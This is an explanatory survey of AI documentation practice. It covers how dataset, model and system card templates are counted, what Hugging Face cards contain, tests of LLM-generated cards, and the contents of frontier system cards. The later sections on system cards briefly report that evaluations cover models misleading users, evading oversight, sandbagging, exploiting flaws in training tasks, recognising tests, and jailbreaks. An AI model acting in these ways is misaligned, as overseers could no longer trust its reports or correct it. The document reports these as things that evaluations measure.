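Even these figures may overstate the evidence, because they treat the templates as independent. Several model templates adapt the one by Mitchell and colleagues. According to the review, Gong and colleagues (2023) add conditions that should hold before and after someone uses the model, and Crisan and colleagues (2022) make the card interactive. If such adaptations keep most of the original headings, the reviewers counted much the same list several times. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes the model card as the only documentation framework that focuses on AI models,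 and excludes the interactive version from its analysis as a specialised framework.

The low average for data may also have more to do with the mix of templates than with datasets. At least three of the data templates in the review are labels, which are designed to be visually concise. Another, by Díaz and colleagues (2022), mainly covers annotators' social and cultural backgrounds. The better-known data templates are broader. Data statements have nine elements, datasheets have seven sections and the first Dataset Nutrition Label has seven modules. If the reviewers used those numbers, the other seven data templates would need to average about 4 for the overall average to be 5.

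Some system templates are narrow too. *Towards an Interface Description Template for AI-enabled Systems* (2020) presents a template for documenting the interfaces of AI components, mainly to help engineers judge whether they can reuse a component. The paper describes the template as ongoing work, so its number of dimensions could still have changed, and it may be one of only five templates behind the system average.

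### Data Cards as the outlier

The template with 31 dimensions is almost certainly Data Cards. The reviewers cite the paper and discuss it among the data templates. Pushkarna and colleagues describe their main template as one that "documents 31 different aspects" of datasets, so a reviewer could have taken the number from the text. No obvious way of counting datasheets, data statements or the Nutrition Label's modules gives 31. Only the reviewers' list of counts could confirm the match.

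If this identification is right, the 31 comes from the general template rather than an unusually demanding dataset. A card for a year of pump readings starts with the same 31 themes as one for a collection of faces. Conditional sections and repeated blocks can make a completed card longer for some datasets, but this doesn't affect the count, because the reviewers counted topics in templates.

A rough comparison with datasheets shows how much of the difference comes from the fine division of topics in Data Cards. For about 25 of the 31 themes, Gebru and colleagues have at least one related question, although they group all their questions into seven sections. The other six themes are:

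- typical and unusual examples from the data
- differences between versions
- use with other datasets
- rules for settling disagreements between labellers
- definitions of technical terms
- specialist knowledge that a user needs

The two templates cover mostly the same topics, but a reviewer who counts sections in one and themes in the other gets 7 sections and 31 themes.

The word "dimension" adds to the confusion because Pushkarna and colleagues use it for their five criteria for judging a completed card. Someone who searched their paper for "dimensions" would find 5, which happens to equal the average for data templates. The blank template has 16 main sections and about 120 fields, counting each conditional or repeated field once. The count rises to over 140 if each type of transformation, such as filling in missing values or removing names, has its own fields.

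The average for all 11 data templates depends heavily on which of these numbers represents Data Cards. The table uses an assumed average of 5 for the other ten.

| What to count in Data Cards | Number | Average for data templates |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that its designers call dimensions | 5 | 5.0 |
| Main sections | 16 | 6.0 |
| Themes | 31 | 7.4 |
| Fields | About 120 | About 15.5 |

In the first two rows, data templates have a lower average than model templates, as in the review. Although the datasets stay the same, counting themes makes the data average slightly higher than the model average, and counting fields makes it about twice the system average.

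### The main templates by heading and by prompt

A fairer comparison counts the same things in every template. The next table gives the number of top-level headings and the number of main prompts, excluding follow-up questions and general invitations such as "Any other comments?".

| Template | Level | Headings | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Data | 9 | – |
| Datasheet | Data | 7 | 50 |
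| Data Cards | Data | 16 | About 120 |
| Model card | Model | 9 | 22 |
| FactSheet | System | 5 | 40 |
| Audit system card | System | 4 | 56 |
| AI Usage Card | Use | 6 | 36–42 |

Data statements have no separate list of prompts, because each element is a short description of what to write. The 22 prompts for model cards are those in the one-page summary by Mitchell and colleagues. For the audit system card by Gursoy and Kakadiaris, the headings are the four parts of the system that auditors examine, and the prompts are the criteria.

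The templates do not grow consistently with scope, whether measured by headings or by prompts. The number of headings rises from 7 in the datasheet to 9 in the model card, then falls to 5 in the FactSheet. The number of prompts falls from 50 to 22, then rises to 40. Each count therefore matches one of the two increases the review reports and contradicts the other. Data Cards has the most headings and the most prompts of any template in the table, even though it describes the lowest level.

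The usage card doesn't fit a trend either. It has more prompts than the model card and about as many as the FactSheet, but only 3 dimensions, as Wahle and colleagues use the word. The review's only usage publication could have been the narrowest or one of the broadest, depending on what the reviewers counted.

A reviewer could still produce a steady rise by counting main sections in the datasheet and model card but smaller groups in the FactSheet. Matthew Arnold and colleagues divided four of the FactSheet's five categories into such groups, including "Explainability" and "Fairness" under safety. Counting these groups plus the undivided fifth category, security, gives 12. The datasheet, model card and FactSheet would then have 7, 9 and 12 dimensions. Nothing in the review indicates that its authors counted this way, but they give no rule that would prevent it.

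Some prompts take much more work to answer than others, so counting them does not reliably measure effort. In the model card, one prompt is "License", which often takes a few words to answer. In the FactSheet, one prompt covers whether the supplier uses data about people and has their consent. Its follow-up questions cover how the supplier chose these people, what they knew, what risks they face, how the supplier weighed their rights against business interests, and whether they can withdraw their data. The FactSheet has about 70 follow-up questions in addition to its 40 main ones.

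The count also depends on the version of a paper. The question list in the January 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets* has 60 entries, including two on the support and resources needed to create the dataset, while the final list has 57.

Headings are no more consistent in the cards that developers write themselves. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names in the cards it analysed. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. The study used software to group similar names, because otherwise two cards with the same content could appear to cover different subjects.

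### Counting with a fixed list

Another way to avoid the problem is to list the topics first and then check which of them each template covers. Puhlfürß and colleagues did this for ethical requirements. They collected requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines and refined the list using three documentation frameworks, three studies of model cards and ten published cards. They then marked each of the resulting 43 requirements as present or absent in the model card template, FactSheets and Explainability Fact Sheets (a framework for describing how a system explains its results).

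With this method, splitting a topic into four headings doesn't raise a template's count. The method can also show where templates differ in substance. All three frameworks require developers to explain the quality of the data, the training process and the results. Only FactSheets covers how the developer keeps a model accurate over time. For the skin tool, that would include checking whether a new phone camera makes the model miss more melanomas. The model card template has a section on factors that influence accuracy, but the researchers found that published cards rarely describe them.

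However, the study by Puhlfürß and colleagues does not test whether breadth grows from data to systems, because it left out dataset templates and topics that matter only for whole systems, such as accessibility. Its count for a FactSheet therefore omits some of the topics that might make a FactSheet broader than a model card.

A fixed list also depends on who writes it. Puhlfürß and colleagues began with ten themes, reduced them to five, and then settled on four, with 12 subthemes and 43 requirements. Another team might have ended up with 30 requirements or 60. But the same list would apply to every template, so the comparison would be fairer than one based on each designer's own headings.

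### Which parts of the explanation hold

Stefan Arnold and colleagues are right that each level adds new subjects, such as error rates for a model or a complaints procedure for a product. This would be true even if all the templates had the same number of headings.

New subjects don't always make a template's list longer, even though a system is more complex than its parts. The designer of a system template can keep the list short by attaching documents for the data and models instead of repeating their questions, as Matthew Arnold and colleagues do with datasheets, or by putting a whole lower level under one heading.

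The reviewers also have a point about complicated datasets, but the evidence for it comes from which fields apply when somebody fills in a template, not from a template having 31 themes. To measure the effect, they would have had to compare completed cards for simple and complicated datasets, preferably using the same template.

The stakes may matter as much as the level. Matthew Arnold and colleagues expected services with more serious consequences to need more comprehensive FactSheets. They doubted that a single complete list was feasible, because the necessary items depend on the context and the industry. By that reasoning, the skin tool would need a longer FactSheet than a service that sorts holiday photographs, even if both consisted of one model and an upload page. Stefan Arnold and colleagues did not include stakes among the five features they recorded, so their figures cannot separate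 the effect of stakes from the effect of scope.

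## What published dataset and model cards contain, 2024 to 2026

Templates show what their designers want authors to document, but authors can leave most sections empty. Much of the evidence about what they write comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model or dataset with a card. The site suggests sections for each kind of card. Its cards are public and share a file format, so researchers can analyse thousands of them with software.

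### The first large counts

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the titles and text of each card for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact, to find out which of seven common sections it contained. The results for five of the sections were:

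| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average card had 191 words, while cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521. Even authors who reported test results usually gave one figure for the whole test set, rather than the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues had made central to the model card.

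Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, studied 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any content. The suggested dataset card has five sections with 17 subsections. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had some content in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

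The popular cards therefore covered almost the full breadth of the template, but their depth was very uneven. Descriptions of the dataset took up 36.2% of the text and its structure another 33.6%. The section on social impact, biases and limitations took up 2.1%, or about 21 words in a card of 1,000 words. (In their discussion, Yang and colleagues describe this figure as the share of cards that have the section, but they had measured the share of words.)

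Five people also rated 150 randomly chosen dataset cards on a scale of up to 5. Descriptions of the data scored highest, with an average of 2.92, while accounts of preprocessing averaged 1.21 and guidance on how to use the data averaged 1.14.

### Newer measurements

Hugging Face had nearly 3 million public models by 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model consists of and depends on, such as its datasets, licence and source code. The idea comes from software, where companies use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. The study used an open-source program from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate a list from each model's page, then checked which fields had content.

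| Field | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 24,884 | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |

The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. This overstates the quality of the documentation, because a fifth of the score comes from fields that every list contains, such as its own serial number. The part of the score that covers model card topics averaged only 19.5%.

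Several fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were empty for all 97,940 models. This can't reflect what the cards contain, since other studies found many that cover these topics. The program probably failed to recognise the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may have affected the results. The other figures are therefore better read as minimums.

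Good documentation practices tended to occur together. Of the models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither.

Two April 2026 papers by overlapping teams compare data cards with model cards. For *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) collected 6,481 data cards and 123,013 model cards from Hugging Face, all for datasets or models with a linked research paper. A language model sorted the text into 12 fields for data cards and 8 for model cards. A missing field scored 0, a field that did not apply scored 1, and other fields scored between 0.25 and 1, depending on the program's confidence in the information.

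The data cards were considerably more complete than the model cards. They were most complete on basic details, structure and collection, and least complete on privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations. The model cards contained almost nothing on safety, ethics or performance. Cards for language models made up 88% of the model cards and were the least complete.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten language models could write cards for 2,541 models and datasets from their research papers alone. All ten wrote better model cards than data cards, according to ratings by other language models. On average, they filled in more than 70% of the expected content for model details and performance metrics, but less than half for ethical considerations and maintenance. The researchers attribute the weaker data cards to papers in which datasets are secondary and there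 is little about privacy or maintenance.

These two results are compatible because the *AdaQE-CG* figures measure what authors put on Hugging Face, while the *MetaGAI* figures measure how much a program can recover from a paper. A dataset can have a thorough card even if the paper about it is brief.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* examines 100 Hugging Face model cards and rates whether each of 11 topics is covered in detail, only mentioned or left out. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, and about 60% each addressed bias and out-of-scope uses, but rarely in detail. Only about 20% addressed interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings.

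### The topics that authors skip

All five repository studies found that cards contained little about limitations and possible harm to people. Authors either left the topic out or covered it in a sentence. The two studies that counted energy use and emissions separately found that authors reported them even less often. Authors were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model or what a dataset's columns contained.

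Liang and colleagues found evaluation results in 15% of cards in 2022, while the *Atlas* found them in more than 90%. This difference does not show that documentation improved, because the two studies sampled different cards. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those for models that hardly anyone used, while the *Atlas* covered only 100 cards, selected to span different types and sizes of model. The two teams also had different rules for what counted as evaluation.

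Changes within a single study are more reliable because the method stays the same. Liang and colleagues found that, after accounting for model type, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week. The share with a limitations section fell by about 0.3 points a week. The gap between the most and least popular topics therefore widened, at least until late 2022.

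### Do better cards increase downloads?

Popular models have better cards, but this could be because good documentation attracts users or because successful teams have more time to write. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether adding a detailed card attracts users. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

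The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. Another 92 models, chosen at random by the same criteria, got no new card and served as controls. Because downloads can rise or fall across the whole site, they estimated the effect of a card by subtracting the change in the controls from the change in the models that got cards.

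| Group | Change in downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, new cards (26 models) | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| First batch, controls | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| Second batch, new cards (16 models) | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Second batch, controls | No significant change | – |

The estimated effect is close to zero in the first batch (−0.2 percentage points) but large and statistically significant in the second (p = 0.01). Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after the upload for both batches, so it can't explain the difference, although Liang and colleagues suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first batch.

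The average increase for all 42 models, weighted by the number in each batch, is about 12%. That average is not very informative because the second batch shows a big effect and the larger first batch shows none. The second batch has only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the rise. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

Downloads are also a limited measure of a card's value. A good card for the skin tool might persuade a clinic with mostly dark-skinned patients not to use it, which would lower the number of users but prevent missed melanomas.

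### Why authors leave fields empty

None of the repository studies asked authors why they skipped a section. The templates may be too broad for most models and datasets, or authors may gain too little from filling them in.

Breadth explains some of the gaps. Some fields don't apply, and someone who uploads a slightly altered copy of a well-known model may have little to add to the original card. Many uploads are experiments that nobody else will use, so a full card would be wasted effort.

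But the breadth of the forms can't easily explain why so few cards discuss limitations, since every model has limitations and the usual Hugging Face model card has only seven sections. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang and colleagues found data cards more complete than model cards, even though the data form had 12 fields and the model form had 8. Safety and ethics scored badly even though the scoring did not penalise cards for fields that did not apply.

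Authors also sometimes write more than the template requires. A third of the dataset cards that Yang and colleagues studied had a section on using the data, such as how to download it, although the template had no such section at the time. These instructions make a dataset easier to adopt, while a list of its biases might discourage people from using it.

Research papers also suggest that incentives matter. Arda and colleagues found that more than 90% of papers introducing datasets described the dataset's limitations. Many dataset creators can evidently identify and describe limitations. Liang and colleagues note that papers usually undergo peer review but model cards do not, so no reviewer rejects a card for lacking a limitations section.

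Authors may also write about limitations to protect themselves. Of the limitations sections in the 100 most downloaded models' cards, 89% contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not for clinical diagnosis or that other companies were responsible for the risks of using it. Only 12% of all limitations sections contained one. Developers of widely used models probably have more reason to worry about blame.

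The sections that authors skip are also hard to write. In a 2022 Hugging Face user study, which Liang and colleagues cite, people found the uses and limitations sections of a model card the hardest to write. Teams at Google had the most trouble with Data Cards questions about their own decisions and assumptions.

According to Arda and colleagues, 16% of surveyed authors in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and producing the required Croissant metadata. The survey took place after the conference had accepted the papers, so it probably missed people who had given up on submitting.

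The *Atlas* adds two explanations that apply mainly to companies. Engineers, safety staff and communications teams each hold part of the information, and detailed disclosure can reveal training methods or data sources to competitors. Both are the researchers' own arguments and do not come from interviews.

The evidence suggests that authors leave many specialised fields empty because templates cover so much, but that they omit limitations and risks more because these are hard to document and there is little incentive to do so than because of the template's breadth. A shorter template would save authors some time, but it probably wouldn't lead many more of them to describe how their model fails.

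### Which fields software can fill

Automation should help if effort is part of the problem, and it clearly has with the environmental section of model cards. Of the 639 cards with this section in the 2022 data, 542 appear to have got it from two tools that train a model and write part of its card. Without these tools, only 97 of the 32,111 cards, or 0.3%, would have had the section.

How much a program can do depends on where the information is. For the skin tool, the fields fall into three groups:

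| Where the information is | Examples | Who can fill in the field |
|---|---|---|
| In files and logs | Number of photographs, image format, training settings, energy use | Software, with little checking |
| In a paper or report | Sources of the photographs, cleaning steps, test results | A language model, with a person to check the answers |
| Only in people's heads | Why the company chose certain hospitals, whether patients understood the consent form, which uses worry the dermatologists | Someone who worked on the project |

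Most research on automating documentation concerns information in papers and reports. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested two tools on 48 popular models, all with cards of at least 1,000 words. One tool rearranges an existing card to fit the template by Mitchell and colleagues. It made few mistakes. In a typical card, it lost 4.5% of the pieces of information, and across all the cards, 1.9% of sections contained something that belonged elsewhere.

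The other tool writes a new card from the model's files and any associated paper. Of the 48 cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section each. Most errors were speculation or citations to sources that did not support the statement. The generated text differed most from the authors' own in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

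The research paper affected the quality of the generated card more than any other input. The tool would help most with models that have no card, but these often have no paper either, so its success rate for obscure models is likely to be lower than for the 48 well-documented ones that Toma and colleagues selected.

Other tests also found errors and omissions:

- **Errors:** Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the 30 Croissant fields from dataset papers. In 16.6% of 9,595 ratings, human reviewers judged an answer partly or completely wrong.
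- **Omissions:** The best model in the *MetaGAI* tests left out 21% of the expected content for model cards and 30% for data cards. Giving it the code and Hugging Face pages as well as the paper barely changed the human ratings.

Most of these results come from language models released in 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't find information missing from a paper.

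Human review does not catch every error either. In the Croissant test, reviewers agreed least about open-ended fields, such as how the creators had preprocessed the data or analysed the labels. Errors in these fields are also among the hardest to spot, because a plausible summary may leave out an important step.

### Guesses and lost reflection

A program also has to leave a field empty when the information is missing. In the papers people checked for the Croissant test, 27.7% of the fields had no documented value, so a program that filled in every field would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time.

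*AdaQE-CG* fills some of these gaps with information from the cards of similar models. Its rules prohibit this for facts specific to one model, such as the developer's name, but allow it for intended uses and limitations. In the paper's own example, the system gives a coding model an MIT licence based on other models' cards. The system marks the entry as borrowed, but the owner chooses a model's licence, and similar models can have different ones. A company that relied on a wrong entry could violate the actual licence.

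Two language models scored the system's generated data cards higher than those written by human annotators, but two groups of human judges preferred the human-written cards, by 3.59 to 3.34 in one group and 3.70 to 2.74 in the other. Automatic scores alone are therefore weak evidence that generated documentation is good enough.

Gebru and colleagues object that automation spares dataset creators from reflecting on their choices. That objection would still apply if automated cards had a low error rate, because a card can be accurate even if its author never read it. At Google, writing a Data Card led the translation team to change parts of its dataset. A program that summarised the finished dataset would have described the old design correctly without prompting the team to change it.

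The objection is strongest for limitations and intended uses, which authors already avoid. A tool could fill in the technical facts and leave those two topics to a person, which would save time without removing the need to think. But the tests of card generators measured the quality of the text, not whether authors then improved their models or datasets.

For the skin tool, a program could copy the overall result of 92.5% from a test report and add a general warning about dark skin from the cards of other dermatology models. The card would then look complete without any results by skin type. An employee who had to fill in those results might notice that nobody had calculated them, and find out before release that the tool misses 30% of melanomas on dark skin.

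## System cards for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Developers of frontier models publish much longer documents than the cards on Hugging Face and follow no shared template. An early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* from March 2023, is about 60 pages long. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for ways GPT-4 could cause harm. Most of the card describes the problems they found, such as invented facts and advice on weapons, and OpenAI's response to them. For many prompts, it shows an early version's answer next to the released version's, so readers can see the effect of safety training.

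The card says very little about data. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, training method or dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

### How long the cards have become

Anthropic's system cards have grown since late 2025. The Claude Opus 4.5 card had 150 pages, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had 212 and 232 pages, according to two other reviews, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

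| Card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The page counts for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1 come from the page numbers in the documents, and those for the other Claude cards come from reviewers. The cards have not grown steadily, since the September card is a third shorter than the June card. One possible reason is that Anthropic gives its full argument about the risk of misaligned models in a separate risk report, so the September card covers only the changes since that report, in three pages.

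In July 2026, people compared the length of the documentation for frontier models, citing 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The 9 July edition of the GPT-5.6 card has 80 numbered pages, but OpenAI had published a card before the general release, and that earlier edition may have been shorter. The Gemini figure is harder to compare because Google publishes short model cards and, for its newest flagship, a separate safety report.

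### What is in them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has nine chapters. The second is named after the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic commits to testing its models for catastrophic risks and publishing the findings.

| Chapter | Pages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Title, summary and contents | 10 | Main findings in four pages |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, how Anthropic ran the tests |
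| Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, automation of AI research, alignment risk |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, attacks that hijack them |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Misleading users, ignoring limits, evading oversight |
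| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model, its preferences, signs of distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, professional work, health, languages |
| Appendix | 7 | Interview questions, websites blocked during one test |

Anthropic reuses this outline somewhat like a template. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, follows the same order. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also follows it, at least in its first five chapters, as shown by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

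OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) devotes about 48 of its 80 pages to one chapter on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, and another 17 to alignment. Shorter chapters cover disallowed content, attacks on the model, health, invented facts and bias. It has no chapters on model welfare or general capabilities. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called it a light read by the standards of Anthropic's cards and said it left out many things those cards cover.

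Google divides the material between documents. Gemini 4 Argon has a model card dated 13 October 2026 and a separate report of more than 90 pages, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers safeguards first, then misuse, then loss of control, the risk that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. Dragan and Popa's blog post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), also published on 13 October, presents the company's approach.

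Chapter titles differ between the companies, so a comparison needs a fixed list of topics. The page numbers in the three contents lists give these approximate lengths:

| Topic | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Google, Argon report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training, including data | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Cyberattack capabilities | 6 | 11 | 7 |
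| Automation of AI research | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Manipulation of people | 2 | No section | 15 |

All three cover the first four topics, even though Anthropic's card is more than twice as long as OpenAI's. The exception is manipulation, which Google assesses against a "critical capability level" (a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection) and covers at greater length than biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic covers covert influence campaigns in two pages of its chapter on agents.

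### "System card" and "model card" as names for the same thing

Companies and commentators use "model card" and "system card" loosely. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later, another entry in the document's list of corrections referred to the "Opus 4.5 model card", which is also a system card. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 a system card in his title and a model card in his second paragraph.

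Google uses the term "model card" for all its models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. The company's Argon report covers filters that act while the model is answering, account suspensions and a programme for trusted users. These all belong to the system rather than the model, but the report's title contains neither "model card" nor "system card".

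A system card may also consist largely of tests on the bare model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, because it wanted the model to behave safely even without them. Its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, likewise measure one of several layers of protection. But OpenAI tested responses to users under 18 with the special protections for them switched on. A reader who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer has to check which parts of the system were running in each test.

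### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas and is for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for version 5.2.

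A model card in the style of Mitchell and colleagues could not separate the two, because the architecture, training data and parameters are the same. Suppose a security researcher asks for help with an attack on a test server. Whether the researcher gets an answer depends on which of the two products they use. The system card therefore needs information about the safeguards themselves:

- **Coverage:** which requests should the safeguards block? Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code, which Anthropic had blocked in Fable 5.
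- **False alarms:** how often do they block harmless work? They do so less often than in Fable 5 at launch, but more often than in Claude Opus 5.
- **Robustness:** can attackers get around them? Anthropic found no jailbreak that it rated as critical.
- **Access:** who can get the looser version? Biologists apply through one verification programme, and Anthropic planned to open access for security specialists through another.

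A third product, Claude Security, searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1 but is open to every customer with an enterprise subscription, so these customers benefit from the model's abilities without direct access to it. On its own website, claude.ai, Anthropic adds safety instructions to each conversation, which improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An outside developer's product built on the same model without those instructions may handle such requests less well.

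Anthropic states whether it used Fable or Mythos for each test. It uses Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to measure what the public will experience. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos as a product with "more permissive safeguards", but in the section on testing it describes Mythos as having no safeguards. The version of Mythos it tested is therefore probably not quite the system that a vetted biologist uses.

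The names are easy to confuse in other ways. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections.

### GPT-5: several models behind one name

GPT-5, released in August 2025, ran in ChatGPT as a system of several models: a fast one for most questions, a slower one that reasoned at length, and smaller versions for people who had reached their usage limit. A program called a router chose between them for each message, based on the question's difficulty, the tools it required and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported most results separately for the fast model and the reasoning model.

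Separate results for each model don't establish how often users get wrong answers, because that also depends on how the router divides questions between the models. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fast model gives a wrong answer to 10% of medical questions and the reasoning model to 4%. If the router sends 70% of medical questions to the fast model and the rest to the reasoning model, users get wrong answers 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% = 8.2% of the time. If OpenAI changed the router so that only 30% went to the fast model, the rate would fall to 5.8% without any change to either model.

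Even this assumes that both models get equally hard questions. If the router misclassifies difficult questions as easy, the system could do much worse than we would predict from the two models' separate rates. Only a test of the whole system would reveal the problem, as with the chain of translation models in *FactSheets*.

OpenAI has also extended its cards to cover products. On 29 September 2026, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's card. A week earlier, it had added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI chose to cover three models and a product in one card rather than publish four, which partly explains the card's length.

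### Why the cards are so long

The skin tool does one thing, so the company can state its intended use in a few lines and test for that. A general-purpose model has no comparably short list of intended uses, and Anthropic's chapter on harmlessness alone covers eating disorders, elections and the sexual abuse of children.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a much narrower document, a model card for an image classifier built for a single child-safety task. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a score. It can't give advice on weapons, run code or deceive a user, so most chapters of a frontier system card wouldn't apply to it.

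A card for a classifier can therefore be narrow, but it must still describe errors in detail. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 breaks a platform's rules, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million pictures, it would flag 950 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. More than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, although both error rates look low. The platform would need these figures before deciding whether a person should review each flag.

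Tests of dangerous capabilities take up much of the space in frontier cards, partly because developers use them to argue that a model can't do something. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A single successful test could prove that the model can help, but to argue that it can't replace experts, Anthropic has to try many tasks and consider whether the model performed as well as it could. The company used both human-run and automated tests, and still describes its judgement as somewhat uncertain.

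System cards for agents include further tests because agents take actions as well as answer questions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured whether the model could finish a task without overwriting the user's changes to files. The main version, Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.88. Another test checks whether the model requests confirmation before making a payment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

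Some of the newest sections cover how reliable the tests are. A model that recognises a test may behave better or hide what it can do. Anthropic's alignment chapter has sections on blind spots in its automated audit and on deliberate underperformance, and it includes the model's own review of the assessment. Astra's card also covers safeguards inside OpenAI. The company judged that Astra had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, at which its policy requires safeguards even when only its own staff use the model.

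Company policies also determine some of what a system card contains. A developer that has promised to test for certain risks before each release needs somewhere to publish the results, and the system card is a convenient place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses (Fortune, 2025). Some of these promises have since become legal duties in California and the EU.

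### Why longer cards contain no more about data

Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5.1 in one seven-sentence paragraph of a 212-page document. One sentence lists the kinds of sources: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Four describe the company's web crawler, which collects pages automatically, and the sites it avoids. The paragraph doesn't include how much of the text is in English or what share is under copyright. It would answer only a few of the 50 questions in the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues.

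A later seven-page section is titled "Training data review", but its headings are about the model's behaviour during training, such as lying and exploiting flaws in its tasks. The article *Behold Mythos!*, about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed, despite the 319-page card.

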